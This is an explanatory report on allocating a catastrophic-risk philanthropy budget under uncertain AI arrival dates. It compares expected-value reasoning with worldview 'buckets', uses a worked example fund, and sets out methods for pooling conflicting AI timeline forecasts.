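# Dividing a catastrophic-risk budget when the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain: expected value or separate buckets

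## The budget decision and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Serious estimates of when it will arrive range from a year or two to several decades from now. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over that arrival date. For example, someone might put 20% on arrival before 2030, 45% on the 2030s, and the remaining 35% on later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

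The disagreement is a practical problem for philanthropic funders who work on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war and AI itself. How much good a grant does in any of these areas depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, and funders have to commit the money before anyone knows the date.

### Why the arrival date changes what a grant is worth

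Some work on AI risk takes too long to help if AI arrives soon. The research group Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable in the 2027 scenario than in the later ones, as does support for candidates for state office, who need years to reach more influential posts. Detailed plans for reducing risk with ready-to-use techniques look most valuable in the 2027 scenario. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), safety research on current machine-learning methods is also more likely to be relevant if AI arrives early, presumably because a system built decades from now may work quite differently.

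For pandemics and nuclear war, AI's arrival date matters mainly because it sets how long the world stays exposed. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, and that transformative AI either removes this danger or changes it so much that today's preparations stop helping. If AI arrives in five years, the chance of a war before then is about 5%. If it arrives in thirty years, the chance is about 26%, so a grant that makes nuclear war less likely could reduce a much larger risk. A later arrival also gives projects more time to take effect. A disease-surveillance network that takes ten years to build would be finished too late to help if AI arrived in five.

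Both assumptions in that calculation are doubtful. A treaty or public-health agency might well keep doing good after transformative AI arrives, and the yearly risk may not stay level. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be unusually dangerous, because early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely before later AI provides defences, and because great powers may be especially prone to conflict then. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* focuses on the gap between AI that can speed up biological research and superintelligent AI that controls everything. The longer that gap, the greater the biological danger. An early start to the transition, followed by a long gap, could therefore leave plenty for biosecurity funders to do. A single arrival date is a useful simplification, but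 it leaves out these possibilities.

### Terms for beliefs and payoffs

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Suppose a grant-maker is equally willing to bet that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2031 or that a ball drawn at random from an urn of four red and six white balls will be red. The grant-maker's credence in arrival by that date is 40%.

*Expected value* combines credences with stakes. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the method with a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not fully cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which. If a partial cure is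 worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of zero (half of 100 plus half of −100). The doctor should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would do better.

A funder who reasons like the doctor works out how much good each possible budget would do under each arrival date, weights those amounts by the credence in the date, adds them up, and chooses the budget with the largest sum. In this report, *expected-value integration* means this procedure. It does not require the funder to decide whether AI will arrive early or late. People sometimes take expected-value reasoning to mean acting as if the likeliest scenario were true, but the doctor's choice shows why that is a mistake.

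Besides credence, the procedure needs an input that Forethought calls *leverage*, which is how much good a dollar or an hour of work does if a given arrival date is correct. A researcher who could cut the chance of an AI takeover by three percentage points if AI arrived in 2027, but by only one point if it arrived in 2035, would probably have more leverage in the 2027 case, however unlikely that case was, because probability is counted separately. Leverage can also differ between people and money. Forethought tentatively thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may do the most to reduce takeover risk if AI arrives soon, whereas funders may do more if it arrives in the mid-2030s, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well.

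A kind of work has *diminishing returns* when each further dollar spent on it does less good than the one before. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* says this happens because organisations tend to take their most cost-effective opportunities first. A biosecurity group might use its first $1 million to hire the best candidate in the field and its second to hire the next best. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky guessed that beyond a certain level of spending on causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

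### Terms for dividing a budget

Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, and his essay explained why it spread its money over causes that look hard to compare. His unit was the *worldview*, a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. For example, one person may think that chickens matter morally, that explicit estimates of how much they matter are trustworthy enough to act on, and that campaigns against cages work. Together these beliefs make a worldview that favours farm animal welfare. A worldview usually mixes beliefs about facts with moral values and opinions about method.

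A *bucket* is a share of the budget that a funder spends by the standards of one worldview, without comparing each grant with those in other buckets. In a 2018 update on its plans, Open Philanthropy gave the example of one bucket for grants judged by their effect on the long-term future and another for grants judged by their near-term benefits. It described the alternative as a *common metric*, a single unit of good for comparing the results of all grants, such as lives improved per dollar. With a common metric, a funder can rank every grant on one list and fund from the top.

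Plain expected-value reasoning can also favour dividing a budget when returns diminish, as Karnofsky pointed out, so a divided budget doesn't prove that anyone used buckets. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good a use of money as each of the other nine. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview and five in the best one, and ten times the money does only twice the good, then putting everything into the best worldview yields ten units, while an even spread yields fourteen. If the best worldview were a hundred times as good as the others, concentration would win by 200 units to 109, so Karnofsky limited the argument to worldviews of roughly similar expected value. Buckets differ from an expected-value split in how the shares are set and who answers for the grants within them.

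Much of the case for buckets rests on *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what is valuable or right rather than about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she does not know whether she must donate it because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

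Moral uncertainty makes averaging awkward because Alice would have to compare how much is at stake according to each moral theory, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Averaging over arrival dates seems easier. Funders will know by the end of 2031 whether transformative AI has arrived by then, and two funders who disagree about this now may agree entirely about what a saved life is worth.

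### Two ways to use a 40% credence

A funder who is 40% confident that AI will arrive early could divide a budget in two ways. Under expected-value integration, the funder uses the 40% as a weight in a single calculation and chooses the budget with the highest expected value. Under the other approach, the funder puts 40% of the money in a bucket for people who plan for early arrival and 60% in a bucket for people who plan for late arrival. Each *timeline camp*, a group that shares a view about the arrival date, then spends its share as it thinks best.

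Open Philanthropy faced a general version of this choice. It wrote that, in setting its allocations, it would have to consider how far to treat worldviews as "agents" with different goals, which could trade and make agreements with each other, and how far to treat them as factual beliefs, which a funder can assign probabilities to and handle by expected value. For timelines, the second treatment at first seems more natural. The question is whether anything about the disagreement over dates, or about the people and institutions that have to act on it, justifies separate buckets anyway.

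### The example fund

An invented fund shows how the approaches differ. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not to estimate anything real.

The fund has $100 million to spend and assigns a credence of 40% to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2031 (the early case). The other 60% covers AI arriving later or never (the late case). The fund can support *fast work*, which is AI-risk work that does good only in the early case, or *slow work*, which builds capacity against pandemics and nuclear war and does good only in the late case. If the fund spends the same amount on each, a dollar of fast work does twice as much good in the early case as a dollar of slow work does in the late case. One unit of good is what the first $1 million of slow work achieves in the late case.

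| First $1 million spent on | Early arrival (40%) | Late arrival (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 2 units | 0 units |
| Slow work | 0 units | 1 unit |

Suppose for now that returns do not diminish, so every million dollars does as much good as the first. A million dollars of fast work then has an expected value of 0.8 units (40% of 2), and a million of slow work has 0.6 (60% of 1). Since fast work has the higher expected value at every point, expected-value integration puts the whole $100 million into it, for an expected total of 80 units. Buckets sized in proportion to credence put $40 million into fast work and $60 million into slow work, for an expected total of 68 units.

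The bucket budget achieves 12 fewer units in expectation than the all-fast budget, but it always achieves something, either 80 units if AI arrives early or 60 if it arrives late. The all-fast budget achieves either 200 units or nothing, and nothing is more likely. One of the main disputes is whether a funder who cares only about doing good should mind that risk.

The two approaches also respond differently to leverage. If a dollar of fast work did only as much good in the fast case as a dollar of slow work did in the slow case, integration would move the entire $100 million to slow work, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4. Fast work gets the money only if its leverage is more than 1.5 times that of slow work. Buckets sized by credence alone would stay at $40 million and $60 million whatever the leverage, which makes them steadier but takes no account of where money does the most good. Open Philanthropy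 did not propose to size its buckets by credence alone; it wanted more money to go to worldviews with outstanding opportunities. Integration gives everything to one kind of work here because returns are assumed to be constant. With diminishing returns, it would usually divide the budget too, though not necessarily at 40 to 60.

Real projects overlap far more than the example fund's fast work and slow work do. No grant loses all its value because AI arrives in January 2032 instead of December 2031, and better defences against pandemics would be worth having even in the few years before an early arrival. Forethought says that work aimed at early arrival can build a community of researchers who go on to other problems if AI takes longer. It also warns that some work for the later scenarios has to start now, because delay would be harmful. Overlap generally reduces the harm from a wrong split,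 since money aimed at one arrival date still does some good under another. The example fund leaves out this overlap so that the effect of each decision rule is easy to see.

The fund first has to find out what kind of disagreement it faces, since an apparent dispute about dates may really be about values or methods. It can then combine the competing forecasts into a credence and compute the expected-value split, allowing for diminishing returns. The report next considers three reasons for departing from that split: probabilities the fund cannot trust, aversion to risk, and an analogy with financial portfolios. It then covers bargaining and voting between timeline camps, how to revise shares as evidence arrives, and finally what actual funders have done.

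## Deciding whether a timeline disagreement is about facts, values or methods

Two people who recommend different budgets for the example fund may disagree about when AI will arrive, what is worth protecting, or which kinds of reasoning to trust. In an example from *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction is a factual question, while whether the wellbeing of future generations matters is a moral one. *Methodological uncertainty* is uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty, such as whether a funder should act on speculative probabilities at all.

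Whether a funder should treat rival timeline views as agents or as factual beliefs depends on what the people involved disagree about. Open Philanthropy faced the same choice for worldviews in general, and Karnofsky thought that the facts, values and methods in a worldview can be very hard to separate.

### Why a fund can average over arrival dates

A funder who averages across uncertain cases needs a unit of good that means the same thing in each one. Grant-makers who share values already have such a unit, even if they expect different arrival dates for advanced AI.

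Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives an example of averaging over facts. Someone can create a minute of happiness for either one human or two elephants, and measures happiness by how fast neurons fire in the brain's pleasure centres. The human scores 1. Scientists know less about elephant brains, so the two elephants together have an even chance of scoring one-half or 2. The average of those two possible scores is 1.25, so the person should choose the elephants.

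Now suppose the doubt is moral. On one view two elephants matter half as much as a human, and on the other they matter twice as much. If we fix the human's value at 1, the elephants again average 1.25 and matter more, but if we fix the elephants' value at 1, the human averages 1.25 and matters more. We couldn't use a brain scan to decide which value to fix.

Karnofsky found the same problem in philanthropy. Suppose a funder is split evenly between an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and a human-centric view, on which chickens don't matter. One grant would help 300,000 chickens and another 1,000 humans. On the human-centric view, no number of chickens equals one human, so the table uses a million chickens per human as a stand-in.

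| Unit of good | Animal-inclusive view (50%) | Human-centric view (50%) | Average | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human helped | A chicken is worth 0.01 | A chicken is worth 0 | A chicken is worth 0.005 | The chickens (1,500 units against 1,000) |
| One chicken helped | A human is worth 100 | A human is worth 1,000,000 | A human is worth 500,050 | The humans (about 500 million units against 300,000) |

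Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in human lives, but he knew of no clear principle that justified the choice.

Some moral views share a unit of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. Welfare can serve as the common unit because it has value on both views. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, also looks for groups of moral theories with enough shared principles to allow comparison. Comparison is hardest between theories with little in common, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

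Changing the unit does not reverse the result for the example fund. A million dollars of fast work averages 0.8 units, and a million of slow work averages 0.6. If the fund measures everything by what fast work achieves in the early case, both figures halve, to 0.4 and 0.3, and fast work still scores higher. For slow work to score higher, the fund would have to use a different unit for each date. It could score each kind of work as a share of the most that a million dollars could achieve if AI arrived on that date, in which case fast work would average 0.4 and slow work 0.6.

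The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed something similar for rival moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large under every theory. That proposal has serious problems even for moral theories, and people who agree about what a life is worth don't need it, because they can ask directly whether more is at stake if AI arrives early.

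Karnofsky gave four reasons for not ranking all grants on one metric, so the lack of a shared unit is not a good reason to divide a budget by arrival date. He seems to have accepted averaging for factual doubts. Some people give animals no weight because they believe animals are not conscious in a morally relevant way. He regarded this as an empirical belief and thought a common metric was appropriate for handling uncertainty about it.

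### When someone distrusts the forecasts

Karnofsky's objection about method is harder to answer. Some people distrust any radical conclusion that depends on speculation about the long-term future. He argued that a calculation dominated by speculative numbers cannot resolve their doubts, because using one assumes that the method they distrust is a good one.

Some timeline disagreements are about methods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Their best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor say these opponents keep asking them what the world will look like in 2027, then in 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasting is meaningful only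 within their opponents' worldview. They would rather measure what AI is doing now and help institutions respond to surprises, an approach they call resilience. If the example fund counts their view towards its 60% for late arrival, it treats their objection to forecasting as a forecast.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord responds to this kind of distrust by arguing that if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, a planner should spread probability over a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the same median but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Ord also thinks uncertainty doesn't justify planning for whichever date one prefers. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't, even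 though the experts also find it credible that it won't.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats distrust of forecasts as a reason to assume late arrival, but the example fund's budget depends on its credence in arrival by the end of 2031. With constant returns, fast work has the higher expected value if that credence is above one-third, and slow work does if it is below. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, which would put the whole $100 million into slow work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030, which would put it all into fast work, although his milestone is slightly different (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, so his distribution is broad too, and the fund can't choose between the two forecasts on breadth alone.

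Widening a distribution can also raise the probability of very short timelines. A commenter on Ord's essay said this happened when they deferred to other people, even though their median lengthened. A sceptic who thinks the case for imminent AI rests on bad methods would find this strange, since they probably don't mean that arrival next year has become more likely. A broad timeline also doesn't change the fund's leverage estimates, which may be just as speculative.

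Even people who distrust forecasting usually make some forecasts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They and their opponents agree that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well and also faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029. A fund can average predictions like these with other people's.

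Whatever distrust remains might justify a separate bucket, defined by a method rather than a date. It could pay for work that people can defend without an AI forecast, such as hospital stockpiles that would also help in an ordinary epidemic. The fund would still have to choose the bucket's size. One of Karnofsky's suggestions was to base it on the probability that the funder would endorse the worldview behind the bucket after long reflection, but that would bring a speculative probability back into the decision. Another way to account for the distrust is to use rules for probabilities that a fund can't trust, which a later section covers.

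### Practical costs and outlier opportunities

Karnofsky also worried about the practical drawbacks of putting everything into one cause. A funder with several causes can advise more donors, keep staff who will be useful if its views change, and apply lessons from one field to another. It is also more likely to have some visible successes that help it and others judge its work. The same concerns apply to funding work for only one timeline. If the example fund puts everything into fast work and AI has not arrived by 2032, the fund will have no biosecurity staff and perhaps few results.

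These costs support some diversification, but a single calculation can include them. Suppose the fund needs to spend $20 million on slow work to keep a good team together, and moving that money out of fast work lowers the expected total from 80 units to 76. The fund can then ask whether keeping the team is worth losing four units. The answer has no particular connection with the 60% credence in late arrival, and it doesn't require giving any timeline camp its own money to control.

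The remaining objection concerns what Karnofsky called *outlier opportunities*, chances to do an unusual amount of good by one worldview's standards while giving up only a modest amount by another's. He imagined a funder whose averaged moral weights implied that campaigns for cage-free hens did the equivalent of five human life-years of good per dollar, 2,500 times as much as ordinary human charities. The funder then finds a rare-disease treatment that would deliver two human life-years per dollar, about a thousand times as much as those charities. The hen campaigns would still rank higher on a common metric, but Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment anyway.

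Timelines rarely produce such a large gap. In the example fund, a slow-work project needs to be only a little more than a third better than usual to beat fast work, so a fund using integration would choose one that was a thousand times better. A project that was 20% better would lose, but people with shared values would not object, because they would expect the money to do more good elsewhere. The principle might matter if someone claimed that a dollar does thousands of times more good under one date than under another. Even then, it would support funding the exceptional project, which doesn't require a permanent bucket.

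### Questions that help to sort a dispute

A fund could ask each side how it would split the money if it knew that AI would arrive in 2028, in 2035 or in 2060. If both sides give the same three budgets, much of their disagreement is probably about when AI will arrive. The rival groups in Asterisk have done part of this exercise. They agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed, or stopped being useful, in that case.

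The *AI 2027* group thinks that research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values, would be extremely important for strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in other controls, so the two groups might write different budgets even if they agreed on when advanced AI will arrive. That dispute would still be factual, but it would be about how much each grant reduces risk.

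It also helps to ask what evidence would change each side's budget. According to Ord, both camps have shortened their timelines in recent years, and many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in only 10 or 20 years. That suggests much of the disagreement is about facts. The groups in Asterisk were also working together on ways to measure which of their futures was approaching.

The evidence has to bear on what the person believes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect AI's effects to spread slowly even if its capabilities grow fast. A funder who offered them only test scores might wrongly conclude that no evidence could change their minds. They accept that their view would come under more pressure if AI agents reached the capabilities needed for transformative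 effects in the real world. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its main disagreement with them "paradigmatic", but explains it with a testable prediction that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years.

A fund should also ask whether the two sides count future people alike. This can matter even when everyone agrees about the date.

### A dispute about dates that is partly about future people

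A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong seemed to accept Ord's broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter's favourite counterargument was that a lot of work should aim at "better futures", roughly meaning futures that go well and don't just avoid catastrophe, and that this work may have more leverage if AI takes longer. How much to value a better future over mere survival is partly a moral question, so two people could share Ord's distribution and still seem to disagree about timelines.

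The example fund shows how this can happen. Suppose a million dollars of fast work lowers the chance of human extinction by 2 in a million if AI arrives early, and a million dollars of slow work lowers it by 1 in a million if AI arrives late. Slow work also lowers the chance of a smaller disaster, which would kill a billion people, by 20 in a million. With a world population of 8 billion, a million dollars of fast work then prevents 16,000 deaths in expectation if AI arrives early, and the same amount of slow work prevents 28,000 if AI arrives late.

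Two advisers accept all these figures, and both put the probability of early arrival at 40%. One counts future people as much as present people, so she thinks extinction is far worse than the smaller disaster because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. She compares 40% of 2 (0.8) with 60% of 1 (0.6) and recommends fast work. The other counts only people alive at the time. He expects fast work to prevent 6,400 deaths (40% of 16,000) and slow work to prevent 16,800, so he recommends slow work. At a meeting, she would probably say that the fund should prepare for short timelines, and he would say that it should prepare for long ones.

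Both would choose fast work if they knew advanced AI would arrive early and slow work if they knew it would arrive late, so asking what they would do with a known date would not reveal their disagreement. They differ when they have to compare the stakes across dates. A better question is how likely early arrival would have to be before they switched from recommending slow work to recommending fast work. She would switch at one-third, and he would switch at about 64%. In other cases, such a gap might come from different factual estimates of leverage, so the fund would still need to ask for the reasons behind it.

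Once the fund has found the moral disagreement, it can average over arrival dates separately under each adviser's values, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each moral view. Both views value people alive today, so the fund could use a present life as a common unit, but future people might then dominate the decision. Karnofsky thought there was easily more than a 10% chance that he would eventually value preventing extinction at a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implies. An average that includes that possibility would give almost no influence to someone who counts only present people. A funder who finds this unacceptable has a reason to use buckets, but the buckets should separate views about future people, and both should use the same 40% credence in early arrival.

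### What happens if the sorting is wrong

If a fund treats a factual disagreement as a moral one, it will divide money that it should have allocated in a single calculation. The example fund lost 12 of the 80 units it could have expected by using the 40–60 buckets described earlier. Diminishing returns would usually make the loss smaller. The buckets could also make the mistake harder to correct, because nobody would compare the last grant in each bucket, and a camp with its own budget might be slow to accept evidence against its date.

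The opposite mistake, treating a dispute about values as factual, can move the whole budget without anyone noticing that they have made a moral choice. In the chicken example, measuring in chicken lives instead of human lives moves the money from chickens to humans, although nobody has learned anything new about either. Averaging can also give enormous influence to a moral theory that the fund thinks is probably wrong, if the stakes under that theory are high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general difficulty for decisions under moral uncertainty. Mistaking a dispute about methods for a factual one has a less obvious effect, because the fund may believe it has taken a sceptic's view into account when it has only assigned the sceptic an arrival date for advanced AI.

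A fund can split a dispute into parts. It can average over arrival dates wherever people agree about what is good, and consider separate buckets only for the remaining disagreements about values or methods. In the original example, everyone at the fund accepts the same unit of good, so the fund can use its credence in early arrival directly in the expected-value calculation, provided it can settle on a figure when its forecasters disagree.

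## Combining forecasts that disagree

The example fund needs a probability that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031. Forecasters' median dates for that or similar events range from about 2027 to 2050, partly because they are predicting different things.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the earliest dates come from AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", the expert-level milestone for which his median had been 2030.

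The Forecasting Research Institute has published much later dates. In April and May 2026 it surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events). Lee (2026) compares the panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with those of other forecasters in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

Several other forecasts fall in between. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the results. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one blogger's distribution. The table also includes Ord's forecast. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

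| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows AI down much |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034, with 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045 |
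| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

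### What definitions and conditions explain

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. Researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that could do every task, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later. The gap isn't fully understood, though the survey report suggests that differences in definition and wording contribute to it.

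Other forecasts show smaller gaps between milestones. In July, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, about four years before the "first general AI system". In January, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029, about a year before his AGI median of December 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

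AI may also be able to do a job well before it is used to do it. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. The example fund is concerned with dramatic changes to civilisation, so a forecast of AI capabilities could give a date several years too early for its purposes.

A fund that ignores these differences can produce meaningless averages. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. Averaging that with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 gives 2039, which isn't a forecast of any particular event. Some predictions don't define their event. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* simply predicts "AGI 2027". The fund would have to ask what Benaich meant before using his forecast.

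A condition can also change a forecast's median. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and its median probability of that was 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so their median without the condition would be later than 2050.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes its dates earlier than those of an unconditional forecast. The group's documentation had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be any.

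The fund can convert a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one by estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2031 if nobody slows it down. The fund thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce the chance of arrival by that date to 25%. The unconditional probability is then 80% of 75% plus 20% of 25%, or 65%.

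Differences in definitions and conditions explain only part of the spread. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is roughly as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, but in April, when the panel was answering, Kokotajlo's median for it was already about two decades earlier than the panel's median for AGI. Most of that gap is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

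In his essay for Forethought, Ord advises spreading probability widely because of this kind of lasting disagreement. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because when two such people disagree, the other person has the better judgment about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no single person can judge all their evidence well.

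Ord adds that many experts' own distributions are already broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but all three distributions peaked in the early years, had long tails and overlapped a lot.

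This overlap means two people can sound more opposed than they are. One may stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other that it will more likely take 10 or 20, though Ord believes both claims.

His argument is strongest when the experts are about equally reliable and are forecasting the same event. If much of their disagreement comes from defining the event differently, a fund that adopts the full spread of forecasts will plan for more uncertainty than it should. Still, even forecasters with the shortest timelines give later dates a substantial probability. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will not arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that would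 fail if the crucial events came later.

A median doesn't show this breadth. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had said his timelines were now around 2030, Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. A few months later, Ord read Kokotajlo's distribution as still implying a 28% chance of transformative AI within that term.

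The example fund could make a similar mistake. Two forecasters might both have a median of 2035, while one gives a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and the other gives 10%. The fund should ask for those percentages directly.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

Suppose the fund asks three forecasters for the probability that transformative AI, as the fund defines it, will arrive by the end of 2031. Anna says 75%, Ben says 40% and Carla says 5%.

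The simplest way to combine their answers is to take the *arithmetic mean of probabilities*. With n forecasters, the pooled probability is

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here that is (75% + 40% + 5%) / 3, or 40%.

The other common rule uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so Anna's 75% becomes odds of 3 (three to one). The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root:

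O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The fund then converts the result back into a probability with p = O / (1 + O).

| | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% | 3 |
| Ben | 40% | 0.667 |
| Carla | 5% | 0.053 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 40% | |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32% | 0.472 |

The second rule gives a lower figure because Carla is more confident than Anna. Carla puts the odds at 19 to 1 against early arrival, while Anna puts them at only 3 to 1 in favor.

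The arithmetic mean makes sense if the fund thinks that one of the three understands AI progress correctly but has no idea which. It then gives 75%, 40% and 5% a one-third chance each of being the right figure, which averages to 40%. Ord seems to have something like this in mind when he suggests that a planner could do a lot worse than mixing Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's distributions.

The arithmetic mean also gives consistent answers when the fund divides time into periods. Suppose Anna's 75% consists of 50% for arrival by the end of 2028 and 25% for 2029–2031. Ben splits his 40% into 15% and 25%, and Carla splits her 5% into 1% and 4%. The arithmetic means for the two periods are 22% and 18%, which add up to 40%. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each period gives about 11% and 14%, which add up to 25%, but the same method gives 32% for the whole period.

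The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the fund pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. For example, a result that all three forecasters consider twice as likely if AI will arrive early doubles each forecaster's odds of early arrival, and the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 40% gives 57%, but pooling the three updated forecasts gives 51%. The fund can remove this difference by giving more weight to forecasters who thought the result was more likely, in this case Anna.

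The geometric mean also gives very confident forecasts more weight. If Carla said 0.1% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 40% to 38%, while the geometric mean would fall from 32% to 11%. That is useful if Carla has strong evidence, but her forecast can lower the result just as much if she is overconfident or misread the question. If she says 0%, the pooled probability is zero whatever Anna and Ben think.

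The arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for timelines. A fund will usually want probabilities for several periods, and very confident forecasts about something so unfamiliar are hard to trust. But these reasons aren't decisive, so the fund should also check what it would do at 32%.

### When forecasters share their evidence

Both formulas give every forecaster the same influence. The fund can instead assign each forecaster a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then multiplies each forecaster's probability by their weight and adds the results, or raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results.

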